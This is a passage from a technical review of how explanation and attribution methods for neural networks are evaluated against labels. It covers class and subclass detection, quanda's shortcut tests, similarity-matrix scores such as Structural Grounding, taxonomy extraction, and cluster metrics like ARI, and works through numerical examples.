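| Gradients | 0.701 | 0.996 | 0.403 | 0.753 |
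| Gradients corrected for curvature (influence functions) | 0.372 | 0.779 | 0.309 | 0.659 |

Switching to cosine doesn't always fix the problem. With the small network on CIFAR10, it raised the score of influence functions on the identical class test only from 10%, which is chance level, to 12%, so length can't be the only fault. The curvature correction is a likely cause, since gradient cosine leaves it out and scored 99% with the same network.

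The low scores don't prove that influence functions fail at their own task. A picture of a truck that the model fits badly may really be the training picture whose removal would most change many predictions, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants to see what the input resembles.

### Labels inside the measure

Gradient cosine has an advantage on the identical class test that has little to do with what the network represents. Hanawa and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, gradient cosine equals the cosine of the two residuals times the cosine of the two inputs. Suppose a model gives an input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and so predicts the first. The input's residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example of the first class with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), whose cosine with the input's residual is 0.98. A training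 example of the second class with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has the residual (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.65.

The cosine of two residuals is never negative when the classes match, and Hanawa and colleagues found that it also separates matching from non-matching classes in a deep network. Gradient cosine therefore uses the training labels directly, unlike a distance between activations, so a score of 0.996 comes partly from the formula itself.

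This advantage disappears on the subclass test, because the only label information in the gradients is A or B. With two groups, every residual has the form (−a, a) or (a, −a), so the cosine between two residuals is 1 within a group and −1 between groups. This cosine can't distinguish a cat from a truck if both are in group A, and in the experiments residuals alone scored at about chance level. The subclass average of 0.753 is therefore the more informative of gradient cosine's two results. Even so, for logistic regression the ranking within the predicted group depends only on how similar the raw inputs are.

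### Passing without using the network

The raw-input baseline ignores the network, yet it matched the last hidden layer on the subclass test. On the seven neural networks alone, where both measures exist, the averages are 61% and 63%, so the match isn't an artefact of averaging over different models. Two photographs of ships often share a blue background, so a method can find the right subclass without any information about what the network computed. Passing the test is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

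A low score can be just as misleading. On the merged CIFAR10 classes, distance in the largest network's last hidden layer scored 29%, not far above the 20% for picking at random within the correct group. That layer only has to separate A from B, so the network may have already discarded most of what distinguishes a cat from a truck. If so, an explanation that mixes cats and trucks describes the layer correctly. Distance across all hidden layers scored 71%, but that measure also includes the network's earlier layers.

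It is therefore best to report the raw-input score beside every other score and to credit a method only for what it adds. On news articles, for example, the network's last hidden layer scored 53%, compared with 40% for raw inputs. But a random choice within the correct group would score about 50%, so most of that gain could come from choosing the correct group. Gradient cosine also passes Hanawa and colleagues' separate test with a randomised model, which raw inputs fail by definition.

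### Training-data attribution and quanda

Later work applies these tests to training-data attribution, which scores each training example by its contribution to an output. The direct way to check these scores is to retrain the network without some of the examples and see how the output changes. quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* explains that this takes too much computation for large experiments and that the results are noisy because training is partly random. Tests based on labels are a substitute that needs less computation.

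*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software toolkit that runs many of these tests in a common format. Its class detection and subclass detection scores are the two tests above. Shortcut detection instead starts from a feature planted in the training data. In a demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues drew a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. When a test picture has the box and the network relies on it, a good method should rank the marked training pictures above all others.

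The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision at each marked picture's position in the ranking, averaged over the marked pictures. Suppose two of five training pictures are marked. If a method ranks the marked ones first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. If it ranks them fourth and fifth, the precisions are 1/4 and 2/5, and the score is 0.325. The marked pomegranates make up about 0.1% of Tiny ImageNet, so a random ranking would score close to 0.001.

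Shortcut detection is closer to a test of faithfulness than the other two because the expected answer describes what the network uses. This holds only if the network uses the box, and quanda lets users exclude test pictures on which the shortcut probably had no effect.

The toolkit also lets users choose the groups for subclass detection. For Tiny ImageNet, Bareeva and colleagues merged all the cat classes into one and all the dog classes into another. This is easier for the network than random merging. A network can recognise dogs by features that all breeds share, so a method that returns examples of a different breed may accurately reflect how the network works.

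Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, used quanda to compare nine attribution methods. One was their own, DualDA, which replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so its output splits into one contribution per example. On photographs of animals, the results were:

- On class detection, DualDA scored 1, while most methods stayed below 0.2. The exceptions were representer points, which also split the output of a refitted last layer by training example, and two gradient-based methods.
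- On subclass detection, no method scored above 0.8, and DualDA came second.
- On shortcut detection, DualDA again scored 1. Representer points scored 0.2, and the other methods failed almost completely.

The perfect class score follows from DualDA's formula. A training example's weight is never negative for its own class and never positive for any other. Since the activations in this type of network are never negative either, only examples of the predicted class can contribute positively. The formula does not guarantee the perfect shortcut score, which is much more impressive. But that score depends strongly on a setting that controls how many examples receive any weight, and Yolcu and colleagues' rankings use the best setting for each test. DualDA also came only third on a test of how well attributions predict the network's outputs after it is retrained on random subsets of the data.

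Another of quanda's scores detects the long-vector problem directly. It counts the different training examples that appear in the top results across all test inputs, then divides that count by the largest possible value. If a method returns one example for each of 500 inputs but only five different examples appear, it scores 5/500 = 0.01.

The toolkit's documentation now also lists ready-made benchmarks for language models. Their labels record whether a training passage supports a fact that the model states, since there are no classes to match. One score averages 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting passage, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 for three facts give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. A method that only searched for matching words could score well, so quanda adds a test of the model itself, which trains the model for one step on the retrieved passages and measures how much the probability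 of the stated fact changes.

### Semantic match

One can find inputs with similar heatmaps or other feature attributions and check what those inputs have in common, even though the attributions themselves don't return training examples. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) proposes this check to guard against people seeing what they expect in a heatmap. For example, a doctor who sees fat highlighted in a liver scan may assume that the network has learned to recognise fatty liver.

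The procedure starts with one input, its explanation and a hypothesis, such as "the explanation highlights the dog's tail". It then defines two sets of inputs. The first contains every input whose explanation lies within a chosen distance of the original explanation, and the second contains every input that fits the hypothesis, here every picture with a tail. The semantic match is perfect if the two sets are identical.

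In practice they only overlap. Suppose five other pictures have explanations at these distances from the first:

| Picture | Distance | Shows a tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | 0.10 | yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | no |
| 4 | 0.30 | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | no |

With a limit of 0.25, three pictures count as similar and two of them show a tail, so the precision is 2/3. There are three pictures with tails in total, so the recall is also 2/3. Both figures depend on the limit, so Cinà and colleagues also use the AUC, which here is the probability that a picture with a tail is closer than one without. The picture with a tail is closer in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. They also use the median distance, 0.20 in this example, to measure how tightly the explanations cluster.

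They first tried the method on artificial data with three features, in which the third feature reversed the effect of the first. A model learned the task perfectly, and they hypothesised that its SHAP explanations reflected this reversal. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, which they considered too large. The distance included the second feature, which was irrelevant to the hypothesis. When they left it out, the median fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. The lower median is weak evidence of a better match, because leaving out a feature can never increase this kind of distance. Choosing the distance after seeing the result also leaves room for the bias the method is meant to prevent.

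The second experiment used pictures of four to nine coloured shapes. A network classified the one red shape as big or small compared with the others, with 91.5% accuracy. The distance between two explanations was the difference in the share of attribution that fell on the red shape, so shares of 40% and 10% gave a distance of 0.3. Cinà and colleagues tested hypotheses such as "less than 5% of the attribution is on the red shape and the prediction is correct", and obtained high AUCs with median distances of around 0.06. They concluded that the network made little use of the red shape. Even the red, largest and smallest shapes together usually received less than half the attribution, which they took as a strong sign of a spurious correlation.

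These high AUCs are less informative than they look, because the hypotheses and the distance both use the same share of attribution. If the first picture has a share of 2.5%, every picture with a share below 5% is within 0.025 of it and every other picture is at least that far away, so the part of the hypothesis about the share is true almost by definition. The spurious correlation is also uncertain, because a network has to compare all the shapes to find the largest, and SHAP can assign attribution to the second largest, which becomes the largest when SHAP hides the first.

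The method is more useful when the hypothesis describes the input independently of the explanation. For example, the network that separates wolves from huskies by snow and lawns could be tested on pictures that show each animal on each background. If the first picture is a wolf on snow, a faithful method might give every picture on snow the same heatmap and every picture on a lawn a different one. The AUC would then be 1 for the hypothesis "there is snow" and 0.5, or chance, for "there is a wolf", which would show that the network relies on the background. But a method that only outlines the animal might give one heatmap for every wolf and another for every husky. The two AUCs would then be reversed, and the network would wrongly appear to rely on the animal. Cinà and colleagues accept this limit by assuming that the explanations are already reasonably faithful.

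## Comparing whole similarity matrices

The identical class and identical subclass tests check only which examples a method ranks first. They can't show whether its explanations for gulls are more similar to those for terns than to those for sparrows. A similarity matrix covers every pair of classes, so comparing the explanations' matrix with the labelled one also tests these relations.

### From explanation vectors to a matrix

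Researchers average the explanation vectors of each class, compute the cosine similarity between every two averages, and compare the results with the labels for the same pairs. The idea comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini presented it in 2008 as representational similarity analysis. A brain recording and a computer model have different units, so researchers can't match them one to one. But if both respond to the same pictures, researchers can make a table for each of how similar its responses to every two pictures are, then compare the tables. Similarly, no cell in a 400-cell heatmap corresponds to "red eye" in a list of 312 bird attributes, but heatmaps and attribute lists both yield a 200 by 200 matrix of similarities between species.

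An explanation with large values can dominate an average. The average of (3, 4) and (30, 0) is (16.5, 2), which points almost the same way as (30, 0). Scaling both to length 1 first gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), with an average of (0.8, 0.4). Averaging also requires each entry to mean the same thing in every image. The top left cell of a heatmap may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so averages of raw heatmaps partly depend on where the bird appears in each photograph. Activations of internal features and relevance summed over labelled body parts don't have this problem.

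An average can also hide variation within a class. Suppose two species each have equal numbers of males and females, and every male has the explanation (1, 0) and every female (0, 1). Both species then average (0.5, 0.5), so their similarity is 1. Comparing individual birds across the two species gives 1 for birds of the same sex and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Either figure is defensible, but a benchmark should state which it uses.

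### Spearman correlation and triplet accuracy

Labels and explanations rarely share a scale. A cosine of 0.6 may be high for heatmaps and low for attribute frequencies, so it is usually safer to compare the order of the pairs than their values. Spearman correlation, the rank correlation in Brust and Denzler's study, does this. It ranks the n pairs by labelled similarity, ranks them again by explanation similarity, and takes the difference d between each pair's two ranks. Without ties, the score is

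1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The lowest possible score is −1, when one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are four classes, and A and B are very similar, C is somewhat similar to both, and D is unlike the others:

| Pair | Label | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| AC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| BC | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| CD | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
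| AD | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| BD | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Method 1 swaps only CD and AD, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. For method 2, the differences are 3, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Their squares add up to 52, so the score is 1 − 312/210 = −0.49. The calculation must leave out the matrix's diagonal, where every class has a similarity of 1 with itself. Including those four entries would raise method 2's score from −0.49 to 0.66.

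Triplet accuracy is the fraction of three-class sets in which the labels and the explanations have the same most similar pair. For A, B and D, that pair is AB in both the labels and method 1, but BD in method 2. Method 1 gets all four possible triplets right and method 2 gets none, while guessing would get a third of them right on average. A finer version fixes one class in each triplet and compares how similar the other two are to it. This gives 12 comparisons with a chance level of one half. Method 1 gets 11 right and method 2 gets 4.

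Spearman correlation suits graded labels that are reliable over their whole range. It suits WordNet less well, because most pairs of classes are far apart there and the order of distant pairs means little. Triplet accuracy suits human odd-one-out choices, because a benchmark can score explanations against the choices without first estimating a matrix from them. Triplet accuracy can also leave out comparisons in which the labels are too close to give a reliable order. Method 1's only error is to put D closer to A than to C, and the labels for those two pairs differ by 0.02. In eight comparisons, the labels differ by at least 0.1. Method 1 gets all eight right, and method 2 gets three.

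A high Spearman correlation can come from coarse distinctions alone. For example, a benchmark might contain four birds and four cars, with labelled similarities that all differ but are always higher within a group than between groups. A method that gives 1 to every pair within a group and 0 to every other pair scores 0.86, although it doesn't show which birds or which cars are more alike. Computing the correlation separately among the birds and among the cars would reveal this. The score also ignores the size of the gaps, so six similarities evenly spaced from 0.99 down to 0.94 score a perfect 1 if they are in the right order. Recomputing the matrix from other images of the same classes shows whether such small gaps are stable. Because every class appears in many pairs, the pairs are not independent, and ordinary significance tests are too lenient.

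### Structural Grounding

For their classifier QPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues use a score that ignores all but the most similar pairs. Structural Grounding starts from the labelled matrix of 200 bird species, which they derived from the attribute annotations, and takes its 25 highest pairs out of 19,900. It then computes

(sum of the model's similarities for the 25 pairs) / (sum of the labelled similarities for the same pairs)

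and the results below are percentages. The model's similarity is the cosine between two classes' vectors of weights in the final layer. QPM selects 50 features from an ordinary network and represents each class by exactly five of them, all with equal weight, so the cosine is the number of shared features divided by five. The Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird share four features and differ in the one that responds to the red eye. Their similarity is 0.8 against a label of 0.97, and on this pair alone the score would be 82.

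Focusing on the top pairs makes sense for a model like QPM. If it assigned its features at random, 58% of pairs would share no features and tie at 0, so a rank correlation could not order them.

| Model | Features in total | Features per class | Structural Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 34.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 23.4 |
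| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 13.9 |
| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 6.7 |
| glm-saga | 809 | 5 | 2.5 |

QPM's predecessors, SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, allow negative weights. ProtoPool and PIP-Net compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. The glm-saga model keeps an ordinary network's features and fits a new final layer with few connections.

Part of the spread comes from how many features the models have. With 809 features and five per class, each glm-saga feature is used by 1.2 classes on average, so even two very similar birds seldom share one. Each QPM feature is used by 20 classes on average. Two random sets of five features out of 50 share half a feature on average, which gives a similarity of 0.1. With 809 features to draw from, the similarity is only 0.006. The comparison with SLDD-Model and Q-SENN is fairer because they are the same size as QPM. Size also affects comparisons between versions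 of QPM. When QPM used ten features per class instead of five, its score rose from 47.9 to 52.3, but the similarity of two random sets also rose, from 0.1 to 0.2.

QPM's lead over the ordinary network depends on the underlying architecture. With the smaller ResNet-34, QPM scored 39.0 and the ordinary network 39.6.

Structural Grounding evaluates how a model represents classes rather than whether an explanation method is faithful. The class vectors are the weights the model uses, so they describe its last step correctly even if the score is 0, but they don't show what the features respond to. Two bird classes can share a polysemantic feature for unrelated reasons, which is why Norrenbrock and colleagues later split QPM's features into separate concepts in MonoQPM.

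Results on TravelingBirds show that Structural Grounding is a poor indicator of what a network relies on. In this altered version of the bird photographs, all training images of a species have the same kind of background, while the test images have the backgrounds of random species. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.6% on the original photographs to 59.5%, so it must have relied heavily on the backgrounds. Yet its Structural Grounding hardly changed, going from 34.0 to 32.1. QPM's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 75.7%, while its Structural Grounding rose from 47.9 to 54.3.

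### Why similar pairs are not enough

A score of this type, computed only over similar pairs, rewards methods that make all classes look alike. In the four-class example, scoring only the top pair, AB, would rank the wrong method higher. Method 1 gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 and method 2 gets 0.96/0.95 = 1.01, although method 2 makes every class look like every other and puts D closest to B. A method that returned the same explanation for every input would score higher still, at 1/0.95 = 1.05.

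QPM can't take this to the extreme, because Norrenbrock and colleagues forbid any two classes from having the same five features. They added the rule so that the model could tell all classes apart, but it also caps every similarity at 0.8. The 200 species can't all reach this cap with one another, because at most 46 classes could do so, by sharing four features and each having a different fifth.

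However, the rule still allows a milder version of the same fault. If every species had the same three features plus its own combination of two from the other 47, there would be 1,081 possible combinations, enough for 200 species. Every pair of species would then have a similarity of at least 0.6, and since no label exceeds 1, Structural Grounding would be at least 60, well above QPM's actual score. The rest of the training procedure discourages this. It favours assigning features to the classes they correlate with, and a feature that all classes share does not improve accuracy because it adds the same amount to every class score. Anyone reading a Structural Grounding score should therefore also check the model's accuracy.

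A better remedy is to include dissimilar pairs in the score. The similarity of AB minus the average similarity of the three pairs that involve D is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 for method 1 and 0.96 − 0.97 = −0.01 for method 2.

Another remedy is to look up the labels of the pairs that the model represents as most similar. Filus and colleagues compute the similarities between classes' final-layer weights and keep the strongest set of links that connects all the classes without forming a loop. They then average the depth in WordNet of the linked pairs' nearest shared ancestors. In the four-class example, the links would be AB, AC and AD for method 1, with an average label of 0.55, and BD, AD and AC for method 2, with an average of 0.26. The best possible average is 0.56. Making all classes alike does not raise this score, because the choice of links depends only on the order of the similarities.

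On 100 ImageNet classes, Filus and colleagues found average depths between 7.1 and 7.6 for eight networks, compared with about 8.5 for links chosen by WordNet's own similarity measures. The networks therefore link fairly specific categories. But Filus and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen links, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement over random linking the networks achieve.

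### Structural Grounding on ImageNet

In their ImageNet version of the score, Norrenbrock and colleagues use the 1,250 pairs of class names that CLIP represents as most similar, despite the errors they found among them. Here QPM lost its lead:

| Model | Structural Grounding on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| SLDD-Model | 36.9 |
| QPM | 34.5 |
| Q-SENN | 33.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.9 |
| glm-saga | 10.3 |

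Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that the competing models have no cap on similarity. SLDD-Model had 14 class pairs with a similarity above 0.99, Q-SENN had nine and glm-saga had five. In SLDD-Model, such pairs often arose because a class had one positive weight and one extremely negative one. For example, the vectors (1, 0, −100) and (0, 1, −100) have a cosine of 0.9999, although the two classes share no positive feature. This makes the classes harder to interpret but can raise the score.

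These pairs have little effect on the score, though. Lowering 14 pairs from 1 to QPM's maximum of 0.8 would reduce the sum of SLDD-Model's similarities by 2.8. If the 1,250 labels average 0.8, they add up to 1,000, so the score would fall by about 0.3 points, while SLDD-Model leads by 2.4. Other pairs above 0.8 may explain more of the lead, or SLDD-Model may match CLIP's labels slightly better. Given the quality of those labels, neither result is strong evidence of how well the models represent real similarity.

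### CHiQPM

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, raised the score on the birds from 47.9 to 75.0 by revising the classifier. They wanted more pairs of classes that differ in exactly one feature, since a person can then see at once what separates the two. Only about 26 of the 19,900 pairs of birds in QPM differ this way, and CHiQPM requires at least 100. The procedure first requires the 100 pairs that are most similar in the ordinary network to share four of their five features. It then relaxes this rule and lets the optimiser swap in other pairs that fit the features better, as long as the total stays at 100 or more.

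| Network underneath | QPM | CHiQPM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.9 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 39.0 | 68.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| Swin Transformer (small) | 45.1 | 65.4 |

The improvement is good evidence that the ordinary network's own structure resembles the attribute labels for the closest birds. A rule that makes classes more alike could be expected to raise a score that rewards alikeness, but the size of the gain depends on which pairs it chooses. If Norrenbrock and colleagues had chosen 100 pairs at random, each of the 25 labelled pairs would have had only about a one in 200 chance of being included. A score of 75.0 requires an average similarity of about 0.73 on those 25 pairs, assuming that their labels average 0.97 like the cowbirds' label, so at least 16 of them must share four features. The procedure never uses the bird attributes, so it must have found these pairs from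 the way the ordinary network's features correlate with the species.

Accuracy supports this reading. It was 85.3% for CHiQPM and 85.1% for QPM, so the extra similarity didn't reduce it. When the researchers forced more pairs to be alike, accuracy began to fall slightly, probably because some of the added pairs didn't share four concepts.

The paper also includes a check in the opposite direction. When CHiQPM is unsure about a photograph, it can return a set of species instead of one. Set Coherence is the average labelled similarity of all pairs of species that a model returns together, so a model that mixed gulls with hummingbirds would score badly. CHiQPM's sets scored higher than QPM's, and higher than the sets that two standard set-prediction methods produced from CHiQPM's outputs.

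### Extracting a taxonomy

A similarity matrix can also serve as the starting point for a tree. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, build such a tree from a trained network and compare it with WordNet. They work in four steps:

1. Run test images through the network and compute the Spearman correlation between the activations of every two neurons. Link the neurons whose correlation exceeds 0.3. The result is a co-activation graph, which includes the output neuron of each class.
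2. Turn each neuron's position in the graph into a vector, using one of two standard algorithms, Node2Vec or FastRP. The vectors of the output neurons represent the classes.
3. Merge the two closest clusters of vectors again and again until only one is left. The order of the merges forms a tree.
4. Name the clusters with WordNet categories and delete those without a name. A name fits well if the cluster contains most members of the category and little else. For example, if a cluster has five classes, four of them dogs, and there are six dog classes altogether, the fit is 2 × 4/(5 + 6) = 0.73.

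After the second step, Horta and colleagues compute the Spearman correlation between the cosine similarities of the class vectors and WordNet's path similarities, over all pairs of classes. After the fourth, they compare the links of the two trees. The score is twice the number of shared links divided by the total number of links in both trees, so a tree with four links that shares three with a reference tree of five scores 6/9 = 0.67. In the direct version, a link from "German shepherd" to "dog" counts as wrong because "shepherd dog" is between them in WordNet. The transitive version also includes indirect links, so this link counts as correct.

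The hierarchy-aware networks in the table have extra branches trained to predict broader groups of classes. The tree scores are for Node2Vec.

| Dataset and network | Correlation, Node2Vec | Correlation, FastRP | Tree, direct | Tree, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, untrained VGG-16 | – | – | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
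| CIFAR-100, hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, untrained VGG-16 | – | – | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Even for the untrained baseline network, over a fifth of the links match on the direct score, probably because the procedure uses WordNet to name the clusters. On ImageNet, the transitive score separates trained from untrained networks much more clearly. VGG-16 scores 0.34 when trained and 0.03 when untrained. Training on class labels alone therefore produces a structure that partly resembles WordNet's.

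Differences between the trained networks are less certain, because the choice of algorithm in the second step matters about as much as the network. With Node2Vec, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 have almost the same correlation on ImageNet, but with FastRP, ResNet-152's is clearly higher. The table gives each network's best tree score over several clustering settings, and the best setting was chosen using the WordNet comparison itself. Horta and colleagues tested whether the differences held across settings, and found that the hierarchy-aware networks had significantly better transitive scores than the ordinary ones on both datasets. But different settings applied to one trained network are not independent evidence, and a second training run might have changed the networks' ranking.

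Horta and colleagues treat a closer match with WordNet as a sign that people can interpret the network more easily. This is reasonable if the goal is a network organised by familiar categories. As a test of the extraction method, however, comparison with WordNet has the same limit as comparison with any taxonomy, because a correct extraction scores lower wherever the network groups classes by appearance.

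## Scoring clusters of explanations against known groups

A similarity matrix describes each class by an average, so it can't show whether a network treats some members of a class differently from others. Clustering individual explanations can reveal these differences. Spectral Relevance Analysis used this approach to separate out the horse pictures with a source tag, but someone still had to interpret the clusters by eye.

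To replace that judgement with a score, a researcher can hide a known grouping by merging classes, as in the identical subclass test. The researcher then clusters the explanations for the merged class and measures how closely the clusters match the original classes.

### Purity, the adjusted Rand index and mutual information

Suppose a merged class has eight heatmaps, four from hidden subclass X and four from hidden subclass Y. An algorithm returns two clusters, one with three Xs and one Y, the other with one X and three Ys.

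Purity is the fraction of items that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. Here it is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs instead. The eight heatmaps form 28 pairs. Twelve pairs share a subclass, 12 share a cluster, and six share both. If the same cluster sizes were filled at random, 12 × 12/28 = 5.14 pairs would share both on average. The ARI is the excess over this number, divided by the largest excess possible. The maximum in the formula is the average of the two counts of 12:

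(6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125

A perfect match scores 1, random clusters score 0 on average, and a worse match than that scores below 0.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its subclass. With four Xs and four Ys, the uncertainty about a heatmap's subclass is 1 bit. Inside a cluster split three to one, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits, so knowing the cluster reduces it by 0.19 bits. NMI divides this reduction by the average of the uncertainty about the subclass and the uncertainty about the cluster. Both are 1 bit here, so the NMI is 0.19.

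| Clusters | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, split 3–1 and 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| One with all eight heatmaps | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight with one heatmap each | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four pairs, each from one subclass | 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Two that match the subclasses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Putting every heatmap in its own cluster gives perfect purity and a higher NMI than the first clustering, although it groups nothing. The ARI is therefore the safest main score of the three. Adjusted mutual information, a version of NMI with a similar correction for chance, also gives the eight single-item clusters a score of 0.

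A small sample makes the score unreliable, whichever formula is used. Randomly dividing the eight heatmaps into two groups of four gives a match at least as good as the one in the first row 49% of the time. With 800 heatmaps in the same proportions, the ARI would be 0.25, and random groups would almost never reach it.

The silhouette score uses no labels. For each item, it takes the average distance a to the rest of its cluster and the average distance b to the nearest other cluster, then divides (b − a) by the larger of a and b. If a is 1 and b is 10, the silhouette is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Eight heatmaps could score this well if they formed one tight cluster for upright photographs and another for wide ones, with two Xs and two Ys in each, but the ARI would be −0.17. A high silhouette shows that the clusters are compact and well separated, not that they match the groups the researcher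 hid.

### Class introspection

Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, hid groups in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, by merging two digits into one class. They trained a network on the new labels and computed SHAP heatmaps for the test images. They then compressed each heatmap from 784 numbers to five with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Finally, they clustered the compressed heatmaps within each predicted class. The method worked if the merged class split into two large clusters while every other class stayed in one.

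They used DBSCAN for the clustering, which doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It groups points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, if enough of them are close together, and marks isolated points as noise.

When Kage and Andreadis merged the 1s and 8s, the heatmaps formed two distinct clusters. Their baseline, clustering the raw pixels, found the hidden groups when they merged the 0s and 1s, but not when they merged the 1s and 8s, even after they tried a range of distances. The heatmaps therefore seem to have made some groups easier to find than the pixels did.

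They repeated the procedure for all 45 pairs of digits and described the method as very effective, but they judged it from bar charts of cluster sizes and gave no purity, ARI or number of successful pairs. Cluster sizes don't show whether the digits were separated, because two clusters of equal size could each be half 1s and half 8s. They knew the original digit in every image, so they could have scored the clusters directly. The 97.9% accuracy they reported is the network's accuracy at classifying digits, not the method's success at finding hidden ones.

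A mismatch of this kind occurred in an earlier experiment, which Kage (2021) describes in a longer student report, also called *Class Introspection*. Kage merged two of the three species in a dataset of iris measurements. The explanations for the merged class did split into groups, but not by species. With only two classes left, the classifier had learned to recognise the third species and assign everything else to the merged class. A low ARI here would not have been the fault of the explanations, because the classifier did not distinguish between the merged species.

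Even on MNIST, the network didn't have to tell the merged digits apart. Kage and Andreadis think it learned to distinguish them because the task was complex enough to make it learn the digits' features. The explanations may also separate because SHAP heatmaps partly trace the digit's shape, regardless of what the network has learned. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the separation comes from shape alone.

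### Planting groups of errors

A classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on one group of inputs. For example, a network that detects collapsed lungs may rely on the chest drains used to treat them, and so miss the condition in patients who have no drain. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents 1,235 tests of methods that search for such groups. Each test has a dataset, a classifier and at least one known group on which the classifier does badly. The data include photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

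Eyuboglu and colleagues created the weak groups by making a subclass rare, mislabelling some of its members, or making a class occur together with another attribute so that the classifier would rely on that attribute. A trained classifier may also have weak groups that nobody planted, and a method that found one would wrongly appear to have failed. To avoid this, they included simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted groups were random.

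A search method returns several groups and ranks the members of each. The score, precision-at-10, is the share of the top ten members of the best-matching group that belong to the planted group. Domino, the researchers' own method, identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers also scored the naming of groups, which people usually do by eye. From thousands of phrases, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% of the rare groups, 41% of the groups based on a correlated attribute and 39% of the mislabelled groups.

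A method can get a perfect precision-at-10 by finding only ten pictures from a planted group of 500, so the score doesn't measure how much of the group it found. Scoring only the best-matching set also raises the score expected by chance. If the planted group makes up 5% of the data, ten random pictures score 0.05 on average, but the best of 25 such sets scores about 0.22.

Domino also tests how well errors are found rather than how well a classifier is explained. It clusters vectors from models such as CLIP, together with the true labels and the classifier's predictions. On photographs with trained classifiers, vectors from outside models beat the classifier's own last-layer activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a correlated attribute, probably because its activations then represented that attribute. A description of the images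 can therefore score higher than a description of the classifier, which is fine for finding errors but not for testing faithfulness.

### Clustering a language model's predictions

Hidden groups are harder to set up for language models because nobody has a list of the skills the models learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that these skills come in separate units called quanta, and introduces a method to look for them called quanta discovery from gradients.

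The method computes the gradient of the loss for each word or word fragment that the model predicts. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues compared the gradients of 10,000 predictions by angle and grouped them with spectral clustering, which Spectral Relevance Analysis uses on heatmaps. They used a small model from the Pythia family and kept only predictions that it had given a probability above 90%.

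On manual inspection, many of the 400 clusters were coherent, but some were not. In one coherent cluster, the model continued numbered sequences. In most clusters, the model predicted the same word or fragment each time, usually for what looked like a consistent reason. Scoring the clusters would require a baseline that groups predictions by output alone.

Michaud and colleagues ran the method on an artificial task with known subtasks. Each input contained 100 bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Gradients were more similar within subtasks than between them, but the cluster sizes were wrong. The tenth most common subtask was about 1/25 as frequent as the most common one, whereas the slope of the cluster sizes implied about 1/13. This error matters because the researchers used cluster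 sizes from the language model to test their theory, though they allow for a large error. Even correct sizes would not have shown that the clusters had the right members. An ARI would have tested this, since the subtask of every input was known.

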